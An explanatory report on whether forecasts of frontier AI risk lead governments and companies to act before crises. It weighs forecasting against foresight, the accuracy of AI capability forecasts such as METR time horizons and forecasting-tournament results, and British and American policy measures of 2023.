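# Whether forecasts of frontier AI risk prompt action only after crises, and how foresight methods try to bring action forward

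## What are forecasting and foresight, and what counts as acting early?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems improve quickly, and some of their developers expect them to become dangerous. Researchers, forecasting platforms and public bodies therefore try to estimate what the systems will be able to do, when, and what harm they will cause. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability and a date. Governments and companies can act on a forecast by passing a law, holding back a model, paying for a defence or writing an emergency plan. Critics say that governments and companies mostly wait for a disaster before acting.

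The strongest version of the complaint is that forecasts never prompt anyone to act before a crisis. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, told NDTV in February 2026 that the head of an AI company had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. Russell also told the story in a podcast interview, which Gilman recounts in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*. In that version, the executive does not expect governments to step in before such a disaster. Gilman presents this as the conclusion of the industry's leadership, but the anecdote is only evidence of one unnamed executive's guess, reported second-hand.

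The weak form of the claim is that forecasts seldom prompt action by themselves. Chatham House (2026), the British foreign-policy institute, writes that "durable governance regimes rarely emerge through foresight alone". This wording allows for exceptions and for forecasts to be part of the cause. It also covers only regimes, meaning lasting international rules, so it doesn't apply to a company that delays a model or a ministry that pays for a testing laboratory.

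People who make the complaint also mean different things by a crisis. Russell, speaking to Gilman, gave the example of Chernobyl, which he said killed about four thousand people and cost roughly a trillion dollars in today's money. Chatham House includes frozen financial markets and autonomous weapons that cross red lines, but also model failures that show people had less control than they assumed. Such a model failure might hurt nobody. If "crisis" covers any moment when a problem becomes visible, the claim that action comes only after crises is nearly true by definition, since people have to see a problem before they respond to it.

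### Trends, probabilities and conditions

*Asking Better Questions* (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023) defines forecasting as making explicit, quantifiable predictions with stated assumptions and uncertainties. Forecasters of AI do this in several ways.

Trend extrapolation extends a measured series into the future. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review that language models largely drafted and the human authors checked. In December 2025, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was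 nearly five hours.

If the horizon is H today and doubles every d months, it will be H × 2^(t/d) after t months. Going from five hours to a forty-hour working week takes three doublings. At seven months each, that takes 21 months, until the autumn of 2027. At four months each, it takes a year. Sarma and colleagues give a similar range for week-long projects, from late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration persists to the late 2020s on the long-run trend. These dates all assume that the trend continues, and extrapolation cannot anticipate a breakthrough or a plateau. A longer horizon on software tasks also does not by itself measure harm.

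A probabilistic forecast attaches a probability to an event by a date. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median answer of AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A year earlier the median date had been 2060. For the "full automation of labor", which also requires employers to put the machines to work, the 2023 median was 2116. Two descriptions of what sounds like one event thus differ by 69 years, so a probability means little without the exact question. (Whether such numbers deserve belief depends on the forecasters' track record, which for AI is short.)

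A conditional forecast is a probability for one event given that another event or policy occurs. Sarma and colleagues explain that such forecasts are needed because an official who hears that some event has a 20 percent chance learns little about whether anything she does would change that chance. In an invented example, forecasters put the chance of an AI-assisted attack blacking out a national power grid by 2030 at 20 percent. They then estimate 24 percent if developers may release models untested and 12 percent if a law requires outside testing first. (These estimates are consistent with the original 20 percent if the law has a one-in-three chance of passing.) The official can now weigh the difference of 12 percentage points in risk against the law's drawbacks.

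The gap between the two probabilities may still understate the law's effect. Legislatures are more likely to pass such a law when the danger already looks worse, so the world with the law may be more dangerous to begin with. The official wants to know what difference the law itself makes, so forecasters have to address that question explicitly.

### Foresight, and whether it differs

Foresight is structured work with several possible futures, done to improve a present decision. It "does not predict", as Alberta CoLab's *Strategic Foresight* (2018), a government information sheet, puts it. OECD's *Futures and foresight* adds that people always do this work for some user and purpose. A ministry might describe one future in which AI agents manage week-long projects in 2027 and another in which they do so in 2035, then check whether its plan for hiring testers would work in both. Its staff wouldn't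 need to agree on which future is more likely.

A forecaster can fairly object that foresight offers nothing that forecasting lacks. A good forecast already covers many possible futures, and these are more useful to a planner with probabilities attached, because she still has to decide what to prepare for first. Defenders of foresight tend to concede at least that some ranking by plausibility is unavoidable.

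Time span does not separate forecasting from foresight. Some practitioners limit forecasting to about a year ahead and use foresight for five to fifteen years ahead, but researchers also answer survey questions about 2047 and 2116, and a ministry can run scenarios about next winter. Alberta CoLab instead describes forecasting as the assumption that past trends will remain a good guide, which fits extrapolation but not a forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance that the trend will break.

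Forecasting and foresight also differ in purpose, so they should be judged differently. According to the National Academy of Public Administration's *Standing Panel News*, the value of forecasting lies in its accuracy, while the benefits of foresight, such as a better capacity to notice change, are indirect and harder to measure. Even at Royal Dutch Shell, whose planners pioneered scenario-based planning, advocates of the method at times struggled to explain its value to the company's leaders. A forecaster has failed if events given a 90 percent chance happen only half the time, but a scenario may improve a plan without ever coming true. This makes foresight hard to discredit, which is partly a weakness because poor work is also harder to identify.

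Despite this objection, forecasting and foresight also differ in practice. A probability distribution covers only the outcomes that somebody thought to include, and much foresight work consists of identifying more outcomes, often from faint early signs that a trend line leaves out. Good forecasters do this too, but it is a different task from assigning probabilities.

Writers use the terms "forecasting" and "foresight" inconsistently. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which compares human and AI judgement about business ventures, defines strategic foresight as the capacity to form accurate judgements before outcomes unfold, which is essentially forecasting. Others recommend combining the two. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* calls for governments to pair scenario exercises with quantified projections, and Sarma and colleagues recommend using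 forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single date. A workable distinction is that forecasting aims at a correct prediction and foresight at a better decision, though the same people may do both.

### What sets action off

A trigger here is what moved someone to act. Most triggers are of four kinds, each with a familiar example from outside AI.

- A forecast alone: people act on an expectation, with no new demonstration or event. Defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan that has not happened. As Sarma and colleagues note, such planners do not wait for agreement on the probabilities before they develop response options.
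- A measured capability: a test or demonstration proves that something can be done, before it does harm. In October 1957 the Soviet Union put the satellite Sputnik 1 into orbit. It injured no one, and most Americans had been vaguely aware of Soviet advances. Within a year Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled.
- An incident: something unauthorised or harmful happens, short of a catastrophe. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down but released little radiation. Before the end of the year American nuclear operators had founded an institute to set standards and evaluate their plants.
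- Serious harm: people die, or the losses are very large. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 governments agreed on international nuclear safety norms, and after the financial crisis of 2008 they imposed stronger capital requirements on banks. Chatham House relies on both cases.

These categories record what prompted an action, not whether it was wise. Sputnik started a race, for example, so an alarming AI demonstration may not bring restraint. The distinction between an incident and serious harm also matters in practice. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency discusses AI agents that broke into a company's systems without causing consequential harm, and argues that the lack of harm makes such events easy to dismiss.

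### Early compared with what?

An action is early if the protective measure starts working before the harm becomes possible, and late otherwise. The date of the decision is a poor guide on its own, because the outcome also depends on lead time, the time between deciding on a measure and having it work.

Suppose hospitals need three years to replace vulnerable computer systems, and AI-assisted attackers will be able to exploit those systems in two. A decision to replace them today is already late, even though nobody has attacked them yet. A developer that can cut off access to a model within an hour can wait until tests show a dangerous capability, perhaps even until a minor incident, and still act in time to prevent a catastrophe. Knowing whether a forecast or an incident prompted an action is therefore not enough to tell whether the action was early.

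Nobody knows H, so it has to be forecast. On Metaculus, a platform that pools the predictions of many forecasters, the median date for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI able to do most economically valuable work at human level) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues caution that the platform's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of the term. If we take the dates at face value, a ten-year programme begun in 2020 would finish about four decades before the median date forecast that year, while one begun in 2026 would finish about three years after the newer median. A median also leaves an even chance that the event comes sooner.

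The choice of event also matters. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it has measurable effects on society. The gaps between these events vary widely. American manufacturing took two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity to show productivity gains across the sector, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. They conclude that labour policy can respond to effects as they appear, but safety and security measures should respond to capabilities, because a dangerous capability can have consequences before most people have access to it. H may therefore fall very early for misuse or loss of control, and a government that watches only public products will place it too late.

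Noticing a new capability also takes time. The *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed assessment, appeared in January 2025 and needed two updates that autumn because capabilities were advancing too quickly for a yearly report. An agency that learns of a capability six months after it emerges has to add those months to its lead time.

### What would count for and against the claim

Refuting the strong form takes only one clear case in which someone adopted a binding or burdensome measure before any crisis, and a forecast was the only new reason for it. Speeches, hearings and reports should not count, because they impose little burden and oblige nobody. A measure that follows a capability test also contradicts the executive's prediction, since no disaster preceded it, but it does not show that a forecast alone can prompt action. Gilman describes a possible example. By his account,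 the US Commerce Department acted before serious harm occurred when it ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 three days after release, because of the cyberattack capabilities the model had shown in testing. He says the government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later.

The weak form is harder to test because it is a claim about frequency. Testing it requires counting protective measures and what triggered them, including warnings that people heeded. The former cybersecurity chief lists the attacks of September 11, the Challenger shuttle explosion, the 2008 crisis and the Fukushima meltdown, all of which followed unheeded warnings. But the list includes only cases that ended in disaster. When someone took a warning seriously and nothing happened, there was no disaster for a commission to investigate. Such lists show that institutions sometimes ignore good warnings, but not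 how often they do.

Inaction is also ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues point out that two officials who accept the same forecast may differ in their values, budgets, options and tolerance for risk. A government that believed a forecast but judged the remedy too expensive did not ignore the forecast, even if that judgement was wrong.

It is also hard to tell whether a forecast caused an action, because capabilities, forecasts and incidents all change together, largely for the same reason. When a new model scores higher on tests, forecasters bring their dates forward, often quickly after a major release. More people use the more capable model, and more goes wrong. If a parliament passes a law soon afterwards, the forecasts, the test results and the press coverage of an accident could each have prompted it. Forecasts of AI also consist partly of capability measurements, so cases where a forecast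 alone prompted action will be rare, even where forecasts matter a good deal.

It is also hard to treat a disaster as the sole cause of the action that follows, because that action may depend on earlier work. International cooperation after Chernobyl succeeded partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already offered a place to negotiate, and the response to the 2008 financial crisis drew on existing regulators and legal frameworks, as Chatham House observes.

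Some evidence can still separate the effect of a forecast from that of an incident. If officials had drafted a measure before an incident, the incident won it votes but did not inspire it. Comparing governments that read the same forecasts but suffered different incidents also helps. What politicians say about their motives is weaker evidence, since they have good reason to cite a vivid event rather than a probability. Some measures also have two triggers at different dates. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each adopted a framework that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a specified dangerous capability. The companies made these commitments because they expected danger, but the safeguards are supposed to take effect when a measurement shows that a model has reached that capability. A fair count has to record both triggers.

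## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress and harm been?

Ignoring a forecast is a mistake only if the forecast deserved some belief. It is hard to judge whether AI forecasts do, because most of the disputed ones have not come due. The twentieth-century predictions of human-level AI whose dates have passed were too early. Since 2022, on questions that anyone can score, AI systems have mostly passed tests sooner than forecasters expected. It is much less clear whether AI's effects outside the tests have also come sooner than expected.

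### The early predictions

Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, assembled 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI of roughly human ability. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where the predictor had given a range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of the other 33.

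This fits an old suspicion that predictors always place AI about twenty years away, which is soon enough to make their work look important but late enough that nobody will check the prediction during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The theory failed, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

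Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts predicted the arrival of AI no better than anyone else, came from a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the public dataset does not classify people as experts or non-experts. The label that Armstrong and Sotala took for "expert" was one of eight describing how a person had reached the prediction, and five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appear on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge the error. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54 percent of the predictions by researchers working on general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. The groups seem to differ, but the data are sparse and the difference doesn't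 show who was right.

Even after the correction, the predictions disagree widely, and dates fifty years apart cannot both be right. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 also still count as failures. The other 80 had not come due or could not yet be judged, so the paper mostly criticised them for resembling the failures, which is fairly weak evidence against them. A prediction of "twenty years" made in 2010 may still be right even though the same prediction made in 1960 was wrong.

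Published AI predictions may be biased towards early dates because optimists are more likely to go into AI research, and journals and newspapers are more likely to print optimistic predictions. AI Impacts considers these the only plausible large biases. It guesses that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds of prediction but still fairly informative.

Armstrong and Sotala had a better argument for distrusting forecasts of human-level AI, one that doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Experts develop good judgement where they get quick and clear feedback, and someone who predicts human-level AI gets none for decades. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress by grind, which takes a lot of money and routine effort, from progress that needs a new insight. People can estimate reasonably well how long grind will take, but nobody knows how to predict when an insight will come.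 A forecaster who predicts a date for human-level AI by extending a trend in computing power is assuming that only grind remains, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many predictors never defended that assumption.

### How to score a forecast

Short-term questions provide the feedback that forecasts of human-level AI lack. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. Checking this takes many resolved questions. Calibration alone is also not enough, because a forecaster who knows only that three in ten events of a certain kind happen can give each one a 30 percent chance and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide which ones to prepare for.

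The Brier score penalises both faults. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25.

In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Three years earlier, a group of superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts) had given that result 2.3 percent, and a group of experts in relevant fields had given it 8.6 percent. Their scores on this one question are:

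Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95
Domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

Both scores are close to the worst possible. But a forecaster who assigns a 2.3 percent probability to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen, so a single bad miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting.

Metaculus analysed its own AI forecasts and reported a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions, in reply to a critic who had called such performance near chance. That is 17 percent better than the 0.25 scored by answering 50 percent every time, but that baseline is easy to beat. If 30 percent of the questions resolved as "yes", someone who knew only that and answered 30 percent every time would score 0.21. Metaculus also makes the more informative claim that its forecasts robustly beat naive baselines, and says they did better still on questions with a numerical answer.

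### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Olympiad forecasts come from the best test so far of how well people foresaw AI progress. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity over periods ranging from the next few years to the end of the century. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process with rewards for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Most surveys don't give participants an incentive to explain their answers.

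By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned in 2022 to the results AI systems later achieved. Apart from the Olympiad result, these results were scores on three standard tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts).

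| Result that AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups gave each of the four results less than a 50% chance. If the questions had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures a chance of 1 in 500. But anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was going to be wrong on all four, so this looks more like one large mistake than four separate ones. It was still a serious mistake, and the superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, were further off than the experts.

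Forecasters in the tournament were too cautious about AI but too optimistic about climate technology, which counts against planners moving every date forward. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore reflect a general optimism about technology in their own fields as much as superior knowledge.

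Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, by about one standard deviation, but there is only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

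The institute explains that many of the questions concerned rare events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change will always do well on such questions but will fail whenever something important happens, as it would have on the AI tests. The success of trend extrapolation matters more for policy, because a ministry that cannot afford a panel of forecasters can still extend a line on a chart, and the tournament gives no reason to think the ministry would do worse than the panel.

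### Extending the line

Sarma and colleagues identify three inputs to AI forecasts that have predictive value. Trends in computing power follow from the economics of hardware. Investment reflects the judgement of people who will lose money if they are wrong. Scaling laws, the measured relationships between the resources that go into a model and its performance, have held with some regularity. All three resemble what Armstrong and Sotala called grind. But officials need to know what harm a company's models will be able to do, to a hospital for example, and a forecast of how many chips the company will own in 2028 doesn't establish that.

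The evidence gets weaker as forecasters move further from these inputs. Sarma and colleagues say that too few forecasts have resolved to check anyone's calibration, that leading tests often stop distinguishing between models within two years, and that test questions leak into training data. Rewording a survey question without changing the definition of the milestone can move the median answer by ten to fifteen years. They are somewhat reassured that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. This shared shift deserves less weight than they give it, because survey respondents, traders and modellers all watch the same product releases.

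METR's time horizon offers a fairly clean test of extrapolation. As of December 2025, the long-run trend implied that AI would complete week-long tasks by autumn 2027, and the faster recent trend implied the end of 2026. METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that is right, the forecast from the long-run trend was about ten months too late, and the forecast from the faster trend was close.

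Both forecasts extrapolated from the same series, but the forecasters differed on which stretch of it was representative, and nobody could tell from the chart which choice was right. In early 2026 a careful analyst could reasonably have regarded the recent acceleration as noise. Following the rule "continue the trend" therefore requires a judgement about which stretch to continue, and that judgement is easy to miss in the tournament's simple algorithm.

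The new measurement is hard to compare with the one from December 2025 because the two use different sets of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones. A set of tasks cannot measure horizons much longer than its longest tasks, because the best models complete nearly everything in it. The full title of the announcement by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This makes forecasting harder, because the measurements become less certain just as the horizon reaches lengths that matter.

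The new tasks also revealed a weakness that the old chart did not show. When METR asked models to design evaluations for AI systems, its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics partly through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, which works best when a computer can check the answer. A computer cannot check the choice of a research direction in this way. Newsroom America reports that it is still unclear how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

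### Did the forecasts overshoot real work?

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks that progress on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks much less than forecasters assume. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) compared the benchmark projections with figures OpenAI and Google had released on their own staff's use of AI. At Google, models succeeded 80 percent of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure was about sixteen minutes, after Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The benchmark projections implied task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

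Part of the gap comes from how METR measures task length. Its times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist working on familiar code may be up to ten times faster. Correcting for a full factor of ten would still leave a large gap, of three or four times. The 80 percent standard is also stricter than the 50 percent standard behind the best-known version of METR's chart, so comparing figures across the two exaggerates the difference. Naam avoids this by using 80 percent throughout.

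Exponential growth closes such gaps quickly. A hundredfold shortfall is about seven doublings, which would take less than two and a half years at four months each. Naam replies that the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend. His reply addresses the point about growth, but it depends on a few months of data from one company and on an adjustment he made himself.

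If Naam's figures are correct, AI systems reached given test scores sooner than forecasters expected, but some forecasters overestimated how much useful work systems with those scores would do. The second error matters more to an official who wants to know when AI will replace researchers, while the first may matter more to one concerned with cyberattacks. An attacker can often check automatically whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't.

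### A forecast that moved out and came back

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, has published the most closely watched dated forecasts. Its members helped write *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that describes the arrival of superhuman AI month by month. In a note added that November, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published, and that their median dates had been somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median date. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, and every other year less, may still see an even chance that the event comes after 2029.

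At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An automated coder is a step towards general intelligence, so his timelines had apparently lengthened since the scenario. The same update moved the median earlier, to mid-2028.

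In August the group changed its method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that METR's horizon had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for their model. Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree about whether the trend should steepen. They preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. The method estimates how long that gain takes to double, then extends the curve to the level expected of an automated coder. Their dates hardly changed, but they wrote that they felt somewhat more confident.

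Within three months their own model looked badly wrong. On 5 November METR published a study of Anthropic, after four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks at the company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

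Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. In their most aggressive model in August, Kokotajlo's, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

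The factor of 1.7 is not yet as firm a result as the Olympiad medal, which is a public fact, because it is inferred from an estimate with wide error bars. METR warned that the index behind its estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the company's reason was that the data could help competitors speed up their own research.

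The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. The cause matters for forecasting because an acceleration that AI itself causes can sustain itself, while one caused by spending lasts only as long as spending keeps growing. Outsiders can't settle the question from the published version of METR's study.

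Even so, Lifland and colleagues now think it likely that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean roughly that a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They got to these figures by several routes:

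- Extending the recent rate of progress in models' research judgement gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's published figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the speed-ups that employees report gives mid-2028.
- Running their existing model, and keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from Anthropic, and the last one discards every run that disagrees with METR's estimate, so it inherits any error in that estimate. The employees' reports are even less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic staff put their own speed-up as high as twelvefold, and METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Lifland and colleagues say they wrote quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt any would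 change the main conclusion.

Some readers share the alarm but doubt the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, "but not so far under", and complains that people are treating it as the baseline when it should be one serious possibility.

Kokotajlo's dates moved out by perhaps two years and back again in about nineteen months. A forecaster who learns something important ought to revise, and revisions in both directions are a better sign than a steady drift in one, which an alert forecaster would have anticipated. The revisions therefore don't prove that the numbers are worthless, as critics may claim. But if a single redacted report can move a careful group's central date by a year or more, a planner should assume that the next report could do the same, in either direction.

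Two assessments of the *AI 2027* scenario from the same month appear to conflict. Lifland and colleagues judged that AI was speeding up AI research five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Naam judged that the scenario overstated the length of real research tasks that AI can handle by a factor of more than 100. Both can be right, because Lifland and colleagues assessed a company's overall pace, while Naam assessed how reliable its models are on single tasks.

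### Forecasts of catastrophe

The evidence so far covers forecasts of what AI systems can do. People who argue about AI policy mostly care about the harm these systems might cause, and there is almost no evidence on how accurate forecasts of harm have been.

The tournament tried to get round this by checking whether the people who were most accurate about the near future also gave higher or lower estimates of catastrophe by 2100. Such a pattern would be a reason to lean towards their view. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither sceptics nor those worried about AI can therefore cite short-run accuracy in the tournament as support for their view.

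The result may partly reflect a weak test, which could easily have missed a real connection between accuracy and judgement about catastrophe. The test had only 38 questions, many of them about things that hardly changed, and the most and least accurate groups of participants were just 0.18 standard deviations apart. The institute says only that short-term accuracy provides limited evidence "so far" about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

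Waiting for outcomes does little to show which forecasts of catastrophe are accurate. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent a year and another at 3 percent. After fifty years without a catastrophe, the evidence would favour the first by (0.99/0.97)⁵⁰, or less than three to one. A reasonable person would still be unsure which of them was right, although the two estimates would justify very different budgets today. One catastrophe would favour the second forecaster by three to one, but that evidence would come too late to be useful. And if a government acts on the higher estimate and nothing happens, nobody can easily tell whether it prevented a disaster or none was coming.

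Vague wording makes forecasts harder to check. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, as saying in November 2026 that there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Unlike most warnings of this kind, the statement has a date, but it gives no numerical probability, so it will not count against the forecast if neither event happens by May 2027. The magazine describes the forecast as an outlier even among people who fear extreme risks from AI, most of whom expect those risks to be a few years away.

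Some forecasts go beyond test scores to predict harms short of the end of the world, and forecasters can score these. The next group of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One is how many international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths the World Health Organization will have declared by then. Superforecasters and experts both expected about two. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent. Neither question specifically measures harm from AI, because the first counts emergencies whether or not AI contributed to them and the second is about AI's capabilities.

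A forecast of catastrophe is more useful for policy when it is split into a capability and its consequences, as forecasters have done for AI and biology. The claim "AI will be able to do X by 2027" can be tested by a known date. A few years of outcomes can't test the claim "if AI can do X, the yearly risk of a disaster rises from 1 percent to 3 percent", so an official has to judge it by its reasoning: who would use the capability, what else they would need, and which defences would have to fail. Recent forecasts of capabilities have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred, but that record gives hardly any guidance on forecasts of the harm that would follow.

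## What did governments do about frontier AI before July 2026?

Between May 2023 and early July 2026, European, British and American officials adopted a series of measures on frontier AI. No AI disaster on the scale that Russell's unnamed executive had in mind had happened by then. But officials may have been responding to events rather than forecasts, because over the same period companies released far more capable successors to ChatGPT, published worrying test results and disclosed attacks. The reasons lawmakers wrote into the measures, or gave when they signed them, help to separate the influence of forecasts from that of events, although a politician's stated reason is not always the real one.

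### The round of 2023

In May 2023 several hundred AI experts, including the heads of major AI companies, declared in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They gave no probability or date, so the statement was more a warning than a forecast, and it was not binding. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) still cited it more than two years later in its analysis of a state bill.

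That autumn the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited governments and AI companies to a summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In a speech the week before, Sunak had conceded that the extreme risks were uncertain and that some experts thought they would never materialise, but argued that the consequences would be grave enough to justify preparing anyway. He also announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. The institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had given £100 million that spring. Neither the declaration nor the institute could compel a company to do anything, but the government had spent money on a danger that nobody had yet observed.

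In *Executive Order 14110*, President Joe Biden (2023) gave more ordinary reasons for acting: fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs and weaker competition, along with risks to national security. He also prepared for future models by requiring developers to report their safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than any known model had then used. Donald Trump revoked the requirement on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as PPC Land recounts.

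The timing suggests that ChatGPT, and not forecasts alone, prompted this round of government action. Researchers had been publishing arguments about catastrophic AI for at least a decade, and governments had done very little in response. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a year Britain had set up its AI Safety Institute and the United States had issued its executive order on AI. ChatGPT was a demonstration of a capability, not a forecast or a crisis, and it was unusually effective because any minister could try it.

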